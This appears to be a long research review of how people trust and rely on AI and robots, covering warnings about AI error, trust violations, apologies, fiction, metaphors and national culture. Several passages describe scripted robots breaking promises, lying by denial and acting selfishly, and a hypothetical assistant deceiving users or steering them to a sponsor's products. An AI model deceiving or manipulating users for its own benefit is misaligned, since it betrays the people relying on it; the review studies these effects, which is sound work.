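In four experiments by Peters and Scharlau, 131 people sorted shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a sham AI. The AI's accuracy fell from about 90% to 45% and then recovered. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but could make mistakes. They also told the distrust group that some errors would be obvious, that human intuition was useful for spotting the rest, and that they should stay cautious.

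The instruction made almost no difference to how often people accepted right or wrong advice. A more detailed analysis, which compared each person's performance with and without the AI, found that the distrust group benefited slightly less from right advice. Wrong advice may also have harmed them slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups' ratings of trust and distrust did not clearly differ overall, so the instruction may have failed to make people suspicious, which makes the experiment better evidence about the effect of telling people to be sceptical than about the effect of scepticism itself.

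Puppart and Aru's text had a stronger effect, mostly an unhelpful one. Their 36 participants, Estonian students in their last year of school, saw eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, half of them wrong. Students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group. They also accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers, but that difference was not statistically significant. With so few students, the apparent halving of d′ could be chance, but there is no sign that the text helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

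The students who read the longer text did not take longer over their decisions (1.56 minutes on average, compared with 1.64), which suggests that the warning did not make them check more carefully. Across both groups, students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them, so extra thought seems to have been linked to more rejection in general.

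The most encouraging result in the table came from Bo and colleagues' reminder, which asked users to "verify this information" and adapt it to their problem because the AI might not know their context. On hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw the reminder accepted more right advice and less wrong advice. But when people estimated how many beans were in a jar, it only made them less willing to accept advice. For that task, advice counts as right in the table if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess, and as accepted if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

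The logic result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each of the 400 participants answered only two logic questions. The researchers also tested two other changes, highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the final answer, and scored the estimation task in three ways. This gave 12 comparisons with ordinary advice on their main measure of appropriate reliance, and only the logic result was statistically significant (*p* = .04).

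### When a warning does help

A warning can work well when people are able to judge the answers themselves. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 university students played doctors who had to decide whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. The answer depended on whether the sample contained more dark or more light cells, and everyone first passed a practice test. A sham AI then gave advice on 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

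Students who had heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed its bad advice 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had heard that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had heard neither. The two descriptions gave the same information, and the difference between the groups that heard them was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group in the second half of the assisted samples, by which time the uninformed students were following the AI more.

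The warning did not detectably increase errors when the AI was right. On samples with 60% dark cells, which should have been about as hard as those the AI got wrong, all three groups made errors only 5% to 7% of the time. Comparing the two sets of samples gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.6 for the "20% wrong" group and 2.2 for the uninformed group. The warned students were stricter, but they also seem to have been somewhat better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They could do this because the right answer was visible on the screen.

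In the third experiment, a vaguer warning that AI can make errors and be biased had less effect. It reduced how often people followed the bad advice only from 35% to 32%, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistake later, when they classified samples without help. A villain framing resembles the vague warning more than the specific one, because it gives neither an error rate nor a way to recognise errors.

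Teaching people how to check AI answers may work better than telling them to be wary. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 middle-school pupils, reports that a practical two-hour workshop improved problem solving with a language model and evaluation of its good answers. The workshop taught pupils to regulate their use of the model as well as to understand it, whereas Puppart and Aru's students spent about four minutes reading. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the pupils' ages also differed.

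Other interventions, such as explanations, have had equally mixed results. Raees and Papangelis classified the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the studies they reviewed, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six.

### Testing a villain framing directly

No experiment seems to have measured whether a description of an AI's motives changes how well people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The MIT experiment, Lyons's robot experiments and Gao and colleagues' writing study all lacked such a measure.

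A suitable experiment would describe the same assistant as malicious, neutral or caring to three randomly assigned groups, and show every group the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Participants would answer each question themselves before seeing the assistant's answer. If the villain description improved judgement, d′, which measures how well participants tell right answers from wrong ones, would be higher in that group than in the neutral one.

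The experiment would need many participants or many questions. Even after 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, the margin of error for B's d′ would be about ±0.6, nearly as large as d′ itself. Many participants might also disbelieve the description, as more than half of those warned of manipulation did in the MIT experiment. The average effect could then be small even if the warning had a large effect on those who believed it.

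Recording what people check would help explain any improvement. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes measuring how much visual attention people give to an AI's correct and incorrect classifications. With a chatbot, researchers could compare how often users look up its right and wrong answers. Suspicion that made people check everything a little more could still raise d′ if the checks were reliable, but it would take more time than focusing on the doubtful answers.

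What the description says would also matter. Users who are truthfully told that a shopping assistant earns commission on one brand have a reason to doubt its praise of that brand but still accept its advice on shoe sizes. Users told only that the assistant is manipulative have to guess which answers to doubt. An experiment comparing the two descriptions could show whether naming a specific motive helps users tell good advice from bad, while a general accusation only makes them less willing to accept any advice.

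## What happens to trust when an AI's conduct contradicts its portrayal

An assistant portrayed as honest and protective contradicts that portrayal if it deceives a user for its own benefit, but not if it gets a fact wrong. The deception may also do more damage than the error if the user trusted the assistant for its supposed good intentions. Researchers call an event that lowers trust a trust violation, and they classify violations by whether they undermine trust in ability, benevolence or integrity. Most of the experiments use robots in games, where researchers can script a betrayal.

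### Why one bad act can outweigh many good ones

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, use two examples to explain why people forgive mistakes more readily than dishonesty. People admire a mathematician for solving a very hard problem and forgive her a slip in addition, but they remember a student for the one exam in which he cheated, not for all the others. Unskilled people rarely solve hard problems, so one success is good evidence of skill, while one mistake reveals little because skilled people make mistakes too. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, so one honest act reveals little, but honest people seldom cheat, so one instance of cheating is good evidence of dishonesty.

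Suppose an honest assistant deceives users in 1% of the situations where deception would be advantageous, and a dishonest one does so in 20%. The dishonest assistant is then 20 times as likely to deceive, while the honest one is only about 1.24 times as likely to act honestly. A user who has seen one deception would need to see about 14 honest acts in such situations to regain her earlier confidence. If a skilled assistant fails at 10% of tasks and an unskilled one at 40%, three or four successes would make up for one failure.

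Trust based on good intentions should therefore break harder than trust based on competence, but only if people see the act as deliberate.

### A broken promise

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people play ten one-minute rounds of an asteroid-shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway.

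Half the participants heard Echo say "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!", which made the breach look like incompetence. The others heard "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look like a lack of integrity. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied pressing the button. Participants then received a power-up of their own, which they could use to freeze Echo's ship or to destroy asteroids for points.

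| What Echo said | Froze Echo's ship in the next round | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3.54 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 6 of 21 (29%) | 2.73 |
| Gloating, then apology | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2.88 |
| Gloating, then denial | 12 of 20 (60%) | about 3.2 |

The last trust score is calculated from other averages in the paper.

Gloating roughly doubled the rate of retaliation, from 21% to 45%, and so did denial, from 22% to 44%. Participants gave up points to retaliate, since freezing Echo's ship earned them about 58 points on average and destroying asteroids earned about 90. But the effect of gloating had disappeared by their next power-up, two rounds later.

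The group that retaliated most did not report the lowest trust after the game, and the only significant differences in trust scores were between the group at the top of the table and the two in the middle. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response, while the questionnaire answers were more considered. Their results are good evidence that an apparent betrayal makes people angry, but weaker evidence that it does lasting damage to trust.

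Echo made its promise to every participant, so the experiment can't show whether the promise made the act worse. Twenty participants said they had promised Echo the same in return. Of these, 90% never froze Echo's ship, compared with 52% of the other participants. The twenty also trusted Echo more after the game. Those who said they returned the promise were therefore more lenient, but they may have been unusually trusting to begin with.

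### Losing the same points through error or greed

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes a game that keeps the damage to the team the same while changing the apparent motive. A person and a robot search for hidden objects without seeing what the other collects. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score, and a red circle takes 100 away. A pink triangle also takes 100 from the team but adds 100 to the finder's own score.

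Trivedi and colleagues used a game in which people team up with a robot that collects objects. The robot looks incompetent if it collects red circles and selfish if it collects pink triangles, and the team loses 100 points for each object of either kind. Participants decide whether to add the robot's points to the team's score before they learn what it collected, so their decision measures reliance. About 100 people played an online version, and the researchers report a preliminary finding that selfish behaviour had a significant effect on trust.

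Nagy's (2023) thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, describes a fuller study by the same group, in which a robot's incompetence mainly lowered trust in its performance and its selfishness mainly lowered trust in its morality. Selfishness did more damage to trust overall. Nagy then repeated part of that study online, showing participants only a picture of a robot called Pepper.

Pepper first proposed working as a team, and for three rounds it collected coins and shared them. From the fourth round on, it either found no coins or kept its coins. The game multiplied the partners' contributions, so the team scored nothing in either case. The table compares the groups in which Pepper offered no apology or excuse.

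| | Pepper found nothing | Pepper kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Competence | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| Ethics | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Honesty, after the last round | 5.14 | 2.54 |
| Participants who kept their own points in the last round | 5 of 23 (22%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |

Participants trusted the two robots about equally overall, partly because they rated the selfish robot as more competent and the incompetent robot as more ethical. People can therefore give two machines similar overall trust scores while judging their characters very differently.

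Nagy also reported no significant difference in how often participants kept their own points. But the test compared two lists of seven percentages, four of them from rounds before participants had seen Pepper fail. Comparing the people in the last round instead shows a gap that would rarely arise by chance (*p* of about .01), and the gap was about as wide in the round before. So the selfish robot probably did lose more cooperation, as in the original study.

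After Pepper, the incompetent robot, had come back with nothing three times in a row, 18 of the 23 participants still shared their points in the last round. They may have relied too much on a partner that seemed to mean well, since they would get nothing for those points if Pepper failed again, whatever the reason. However, the bonus for a high team score was large enough to make the gamble reasonable.

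### An error or a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) used a conflict between a person's safety and a team's goal, which is more realistic than a robot hoarding points it has no use for. On two simulated military missions, 44 students followed a partner that was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half.

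On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The partner later told the student either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
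| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion itself lowered ratings of the partner's ability about twice as much as ratings of its benevolence and integrity, which suggests that participants first took it for a mistake. Ratings of benevolence and integrity almost fully recovered when the partner admitted an error. If it instead admitted a deliberate choice, integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further, even though the partner gained nothing and the researchers had asked participants to be quick.

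Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence that a deliberate act damages an agent's perceived goodwill more than an error with the same consequences. The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because only the explanation about the sensor included an admission of failure ("I failed to advise you correctly"), which made it sound like an apology. Participants also liked the partner less after it admitted acting deliberately, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

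### Experiments that found smaller differences

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, found that motives mattered much less in a game with real money. Each of 44 participants started with $50 and lent up to $13 per round to a partner, either a person or a humanoid robot, who collected valuable boxes in a virtual maze. In two of the five rounds, the partner did one of three things:

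- It ran into buildings and searched empty areas (an ability violation).
- It collected mostly boxes whose value it couldn't share (a benevolence violation).
- It performed well but returned less than it had promised (an integrity violation).

Participants got the same amount back in each case. They lent less after these violations, but the kind of violation had no detectable effect on how much they lent or how they rated the partner's benevolence and integrity. Those ratings fell even when the partner had merely performed badly. The experiment had only about 15 people for each kind of violation, so it could have missed anything short of a very large difference, and the researchers call it underpowered.

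Participants also risked more money with the robot than with the human partner after the violations. One explanation the researchers offer is that people may not see a robot as able to betray them. Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*. Benevolence and integrity violations reduced participants' positive feelings more when a human committed them, but ability violations had a larger effect when a robot committed them.

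People seem to apply moral standards to robots. When a humanoid robot and a woman gave the same answers to moral dilemmas on video, 402 Americans rated the bad answers about equally bad from either speaker. A live version with 92 people gave broadly similar results. But someone can think an act is bad without thinking that the robot chose it. In the live version, people trusted the woman less both when she gave bad answers and when they held her responsible for them. They trusted the robot less when it gave bad answers, whether or not they held it responsible.

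The experiments may therefore disagree partly because people did not always see the machine as having a choice, and partly because its motive was more obvious in some experiments than in others. Echo gloated, Pepper's decision to keep its coins appeared on the screen, and the partner on the military missions gave its reasons, but participants in the maze game had to infer a motive from the colour of some boxes or from an unexplained shortfall. Kox and colleagues' participants reacted to the robot's choice much as they did to the soldier's, although earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A plainly stated reason may be enough to make people treat a machine's act as a choice, although both partners in that experiment were characters on a screen.

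Stakes may matter too. Participants could lose their own money only in the maze game, and people with money at risk may care more about how much they get back than about why it is less than they expected. Physical presence seems to explain less. Echo and the robot in the maze game were both physically present, yet the results differed, and Pepper appeared only as a picture but still lost most of its reputation for honesty.

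### Apologies, denials and offers to make amends

If a selfish act is strong evidence of bad character, apologising for it may damage trust further by confirming that it was deliberate. Sebo and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which people watched a job interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. People trusted candidates accused of not knowing the tax code more if they apologised, but trusted those accused of deliberate misfiling more if they denied it.

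The trust scores for Echo point the same way, although the advantage of denial after gloating was small enough to be chance. Denial also made participants more likely to retaliate. Echo's denial was also a lie, and Sebo and colleagues warn that people trust a liar even less once they discover the lie. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025), a laboratory study, found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or an offer of compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest.

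Nagy's full experiment, with more than 200 people, compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence. In the published version, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), compensation did the most to raise trust and willingness to work with the robot again. But when Pepper was incompetent, its "compensation" was a promise to do better, such as by finding extra coins for the team, and it found no coins in the remaining rounds. So a well-chosen message can repair trust even when the machine's performance doesn't justify it.

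Messages meant to repair trust may stop working if an AI keeps failing. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley-Michigan, 2023) reports that apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three mistakes.

### Whether a guardian label raises the cost of the first failure

No experiment seems to have given people a guardian, neutral or villain description of the same AI and then varied whether it failed by error or by choice, so it is unknown whether people lose more trust after a first failure if the AI was described as a guardian. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes the closest attempt, in which 75 people searched a virtual maze with a drone. The researchers planned to vary what participants knew beforehand about the drone's abilities or intentions, and whether its bad advice came from an error or a choice. So few participants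 followed the drone's advice that the researchers could not carry out their planned analyses.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a friendly persona can make failures more damaging to trust. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that conversational mistakes aroused more suspicion and lowered trust more when the robot was expressive than when it was emotionless. The article explains that people saw the mistakes as social violations rather than technical faults. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?*, also found that people trusted a robot less when its words didn't match its non-verbal behaviour. This evidence is indirect because neither an expressive manner nor a mismatched gesture is a claim to have good intentions.

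After an AI deceives them, users who saw it labeled a guardian could lose more trust than users who saw no label, yet still trust it more. Suppose the label makes one user 90% sure that an assistant is honest, while another user, who has seen no label, is 50% sure. Both then catch it in a deception that is 20 times as likely to come from a dishonest assistant as from an honest one. If they update their beliefs correctly, the first user's confidence falls by 59 percentage points, to 31%, and the second's falls by 45 points, to 5%.

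The label would leave the first user with less trust than the second only if it made the deception more than nine times as incriminating. That might happen if the label were an explicit promise that an honest assistant would almost never break. A vague description such as "caring" isn't a promise of that kind, so it seems more likely to soften the effect of the first deception than to worsen it.

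Honest mistakes probably reduce trust in a supposed guardian less than deception does. Participants in the military missions restored their ratings of the partner's benevolence once it blamed a weak sensor, and most of Nagy's participants kept sharing points with a robot that found nothing. A guardian label could encourage forgiveness by making an innocent explanation seem more likely. But if users take the label as a sign of ability, as they did in the MIT experiment, it could make them less forgiving, because an ordinary error would fall short of their higher expectations.

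A chatbot's wrong answers usually don't suggest a motive, so a guardian label might lead users to forgive errors that should make them check its answers more. The label would be less likely to make them forgive conduct that does suggest a motive, such as steering users towards a sponsor's product or the kinds of misconduct that companies have reported in their own deployed models.

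## How far films, metaphors and national culture carry over into behaviour

Most people have seen a malicious machine on screen long before they read a company's description of its assistant. A common claim is that killer-robot stories have made the public distrust machines. If so, many users start with a suspicious cultural prior, a belief about machines that they bring from stories, media or society. Companies would then have some excuse for guardian framings, because these would correct an unfair first impression.

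Researchers can't randomly assign people a culture, so they have asked adults which fictional robots they know and compared the answers with how those adults feel about real robots.

### Fictional robots and a real one

In *Optimus Primed*, Banks (2020) surveyed 410 American adults who roughly matched the national population. Participants first described in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named up to nine robot characters from memory and rated how good each one was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray, rated their trust in it, and said whether they would accept an invitation to work with it on a project.

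Banks used text-analysis software to find the most common words in participants' descriptions of robots and group them into themes. None of the 25 most common words had to do with danger, although violence should have turned up if films had taught people to think of robots as killers. About 79% of participants mentioned how robots relate to humans, 78% mentioned the tasks robots perform, and 72% mentioned programming. Neither the number of characters people named nor their ratings of those characters predicted which themes they mentioned.

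The number of characters did not predict people's judgements of Ray either. But the published statistics imply that the test included only 49 of the 410 participants, so Banks could easily have missed a modest link.

People who remembered their characters as good and, above all, as sympathetic tended to trust Ray more, credit it with more feeling and accept the invitation more often. Banks used canonical correlation, which finds the combination of character ratings that correlates most strongly with a combination of judgements about Ray, but even these two combinations shared only 7% of their variation.

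The link could also have more ordinary explanations. Some people rate everything generously, which would connect their scores for WALL-E and Ray. Participants had also been thinking about film robots a few minutes before they saw Ray, so the characters may have influenced them more than they would in everyday life.

Viewers don't always turn against a machine that is hostile on screen. The Terminator and Ultron were among the characters that most often received the highest sympathy ratings. Ultron tries to wipe out humanity, and the Terminator hunts the heroine in the first film but protects her son in the second.

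In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) looked at good and bad characters separately. They showed 433 people with a European cultural background a list of 16 films and series and asked which of 25 robot characters they remembered. Based on the participants' ratings, the researchers classed eight robots as good, such as R2-D2, and nine as bad, such as HAL 9000.

People who knew more of the bad robots were more likely to expect that real robots would become a threat, for example by trying to free themselves from humans. Knowledge one standard deviation higher went with expectations of a threat 0.28 standard deviations higher, but it did not predict general anxiety about humanoid robots. Knowledge of bad robots, knowledge of good robots, news reports and contact with real robots together explained only about 5% of the variation in expectations of a threat.

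Participants went through the list of films before answering the questions about threats, which described common science-fiction plots. Someone who had just been thinking about HAL 9000 may have found a robot revolt easier to imagine. The survey therefore supports a narrow version of the claim, that people who know more robot villains are somewhat more inclined to expect trouble from robots in future. A person can hold that belief and still follow a chatbot's advice on everyday tasks such as cooking.

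### Why remembering films can't show what films do

In another survey, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) questioned 379 older adults with an average age of 66 for *The Hollywood robot syndrome*. Those who recalled more films with robots reported less anxiety about robots, and those who recalled human-like or sympathetic robots had more positive attitudes. According to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, the link between recalling more films and feeling less anxiety seemed to hold even when the robots were threatening.

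The survey doesn't show that films like *The Terminator* reassure pensioners. Participants could list up to three films. Of the 379 participants, 160 listed one, 129 listed two and 90 listed three, so everyone remembered at least one. The survey therefore compared people who remembered a few robot films with people who remembered slightly more, and it can't show how either group differs from people who have never seen one.

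Anxiety could also affect how many films people recall, because those who find robots frightening may avoid films about them or forget them sooner. Or a third factor could affect both recall and anxiety. Enthusiasm for technology is a likely candidate, since enthusiasts probably watch more science fiction and fear machines less. If enthusiasm had a correlation of 0.4 with the number of films recalled and −0.4 with anxiety, it alone would create a correlation of −0.16 between films recalled and anxiety (0.4 × −0.4).

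In Horstmann and Krämer's data, people who liked technology more were less anxious and had more experience of robots, a measure that depended mostly on how many fictional robots they knew. People who knew more good robots were also significantly less anxious, but when the researchers accounted for liking for technology and confidence in using it, this link shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant.

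Banks partly repeated Sundar and colleagues' survey, this time with adults of all ages. She again found that people who felt more sympathy for fictional robots had warmer feelings towards a real one, but she did not find the same for people who remembered more robots. The link with sympathy is therefore better supported, but it is still weak, and people's attitudes to robots could also influence how they remember fictional ones.

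None of the three surveys observed anyone using a machine. Banks's came closest, with a hypothetical invitation to work with Ray. The surveys give little reason to think that killer-robot stories make people reject a machine's help, but they don't rule it out.

### The metaphors people choose for AI

Most people in these surveys had little experience of the machines they were judging. Only 11% of Horstmann and Krämer's participants had ever encountered a social robot. Many people with opinions about chatbots, however, have used one.

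Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 answers. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. These participants supplied their own metaphors, whereas Khadpe and colleagues had chosen metaphors for a chatbot and measured people's responses.

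The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, with about 10% of answers each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Some of the robot answers mentioned the Terminator. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief, and 141 compared it to a god. People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more and were more willing to use it in future, while those who called it a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it.

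Cheng and colleagues then checked how much the metaphors improved predictions based on people's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, and on the survey date.

| Information added to the prediction | Variation in trust explained | Variation in willingness to use AI explained |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, use of AI and date | 12% | 10% |
| Which of the 20 metaphors a person chose | +3% | +2% |
| How warm, competent and human-like the metaphor was | +6% | +5% |
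| Total | 21% | 18% |

The added 3% and 2% are small partly because the metaphors most strongly linked to trust are rare. If a share *p* of people choose a metaphor, and their trust differs from everyone else's by *d* standard deviations, the metaphor explains about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² of the variation in trust. For the 57 people who chose "thief", *p* is about 0.005. Even if they trusted AI a full standard deviation less than other people, the metaphor would explain only 0.5% of the variation. A metaphor can therefore be linked to a strong attitude among the few people who choose it and still be nearly useless for predicting what the public thinks.

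The warmth scores added more, but they are rough. A language model produced them by comparing each answer with lists of warm and cold words. It gave "Shoddy thief" a positive score for warmth and "Like an imaginary friend" a negative one. Such mistakes may partly cancel out when averaged over thousands of answers. Cheng and colleagues found that the average warmth of the metaphors rose by 41% over the period, while their average competence fell by 8%. Americans' metaphors showed no sign that stories about hostile machines were turning them against AI in those months.

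How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of both trust and willingness to use it. Use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more. The same problem affects the metaphors, because thinking of AI as a thief may make people distrust it, or people who already distrust it may call it a thief. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. Willingness to use AI is also only what people say they will do.

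### Cooperation in Japan and the United States

Better evidence about behaviour comes from comparisons between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played games for small sums of money in the summer of 2021, with 604 Americans who had played the same games in an earlier study. Each person played once, with either another person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

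In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

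| Share of participants who cooperated | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The clearest difference is in the second row, where 56% of Japanese participants shared the points equally with an AI that had already cooperated, compared with 34% of Americans. Participants who took all the points from an AI also felt guiltier in Japan than in the US, with averages of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

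This difference is weak evidence about trust, because the second player already knows that the AI has cooperated and has nothing to fear from it. The first player takes the risk, giving up a safe 30 points and depending on the other player. In that role, 79% of Japanese participants and 78% of Americans relied on the AI, and in both countries the share was at least as high as with a person.

Their reliance was also reasonable. Passing the decision on earns more points on average than the 30 from not doing so if the second player shares more than 43% of the time, because sharing gives the first player 70 points. The AI shared about 66% of the time in Japan and 75% in the US, because the researchers had matched it to human players. People in the two countries were almost equally willing to depend on a cooperative machine, but differed in how fairly they treated it.

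The paper's summary overstates the findings by calling the exploitation of machines absent in Japan. Japanese second players were 10 percentage points less likely to share with an AI than with a person, and Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed across the two games. They have better evidence that the gap between how participants treated people and machines was smaller in Japan than in the US (*p* = .006 in the trust game), though even this was not clear in the prisoner's dilemma. The Japanese participants played before ChatGPT existed, so behaviour in both countries may have changed since.

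### Animism and its rivals

A popular explanation for such differences is animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, which has a long history in Japan. On this view, Japanese people find it natural to see a machine as a kind of being, so they should attribute feelings to it, like it more and treat it more like a person.

The trust game results fit the last of these predictions, and Karpus and colleagues cite research in which more Japanese people than Americans believed that robots can have emotions. But they also cite a review of 50 studies which found that people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in Western countries do, possibly because people in Japan and Korea see more robots and have more realistic expectations of them. The review doesn't necessarily contradict the trust game results, because people can treat a machine fairly without having a high opinion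 of it.

Karpus and colleagues also controlled for participants' religiosity, age, gender and knowledge of economics, and the difference between the countries did not shrink. This weakens a simple religious explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a person can feel that an old doll deserves a respectful farewell without calling themselves religious. A better test would be to ask people directly whether objects can have spirits and see whether their answers explain how they treat the AI. The researchers also mention that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's winnings.

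A recent survey of chatbot users is harder to reconcile with the idea that animism makes chatbots seem more alive, because Japan fell into the same lower-scoring group as Germany. In the first part of their study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to GPT-4o for about four minutes and rate how human-like it was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.98 among participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

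The four countries with the lower average are all rich, which suggests that income, or something that goes with it, may explain the gap. Experience with AI could also contribute, although people who used AI more did not differ significantly in how human-like they found it. Some of the gap may also arise because people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others. With only ten countries, the survey can't separate these explanations. Income also can't explain why Japan and the US differ in the trust game, since both are rich and have plenty of experience with robots and AI.

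The questions may have influenced the answers. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot, 78% called it at least somewhat empathetic. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, only 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or morality. They talked much more about how the conversation flowed and how fast the replies came. A national average for "empathetic" may therefore reflect a judgement that most people hadn't made until someone asked.

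*CompanionSim* is another reason to be cautious about averages. Nigerian participants gave chatbots higher ratings than participants in the other three countries did, including the US and the UK, but people in all four countries reacted similarly when a chatbot behaved like a companion. In that study, nationality seems to have affected people's baseline ratings more than their responses to the chatbot's behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that reactions to human-like design varied by country, but they used live conversations and *CompanionSim* used simulated ones, so both results may be right.

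What people want from AI also varies, both between and within countries. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents cared less about controlling it and more about feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled both groups, which shows that a national average can hide differences within a country. Ge and colleagues attribute the differences between the groups to whether people see themselves as separate from their surroundings or as part of them, a broader idea than animism.

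People who want a connection with AI don't necessarily treat it well. Karpus and colleagues mention a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles in traffic than vehicles with human drivers. That is closer to the American results in the trust game than to the Japanese ones, so there is probably no single "East Asian" attitude to machines.

Ge and colleagues suggest that films reflect these cultural ideas. They contrast *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which an android reads poems to a dying woman, with American films such as *The Terminator*. If they are right, stories and attitudes could be correlated because both come from the same culture, without the stories causing the attitudes. But the contrast oversimplifies a little, since American studios also created WALL-E and R2-D2, and Horstmann and Krämer's participants knew slightly more good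 robots than bad ones.

### Fear of the machine and distrust of its makers

A person may distrust AI because they think the machine has bad intentions or because they think the company behind it does. Surveys that measure only "trust in AI" don't distinguish between these reasons. When Cheng and colleagues' participants called AI a thief, they were often complaining about plagiarism and lost jobs. Those are complaints about how companies build and sell AI, even though calling AI a thief blames the software.

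People's worries about household robots show the same mixture. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) asked 163 German students to list the benefits and drawbacks of having a social robot at home. The benefits included help and companionship, and the drawbacks included social isolation and risks to privacy and data security. Worries about privacy are mostly about who receives the data. Students who had read about a more independent version of the robot felt more torn about it, but this difference was no longer significant after accounting for how comfortable each student was with technology. Someone with strong feelings on both sides may choose the middle of a rating scale and look indifferent.

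Trust in AI companies seems to matter when people decide whether to use AI. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), respondents chose between a human doctor and an AI system for a diagnosis. Those with more trust in AI companies were more likely to choose the AI (an odds ratio of 1.29, where 1 would mean no difference), and those who considered religion important were less likely to (0.64). The two figures may rest on different scales, so they don't show which factor matters more. Religion can go with less acceptance of machines, as it did here, as well as more, so anyone who explains acceptance by "religious tradition" has to say which tradition and why.

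In the trust game, the AI's points benefited no human, and the researchers never suggested otherwise. Karpus and colleagues cite evidence that people share more with a computer when they know that another person will receive its earnings. Many Americans who felt little guilt about exploiting a machine might have behaved differently if its winnings had gone to a person or company, and their behaviour might also have depended on whether the recipient was a nurse or a technology company. In everyday use, people or companies nearly always have a stake in the AI, so the results may not carry over.

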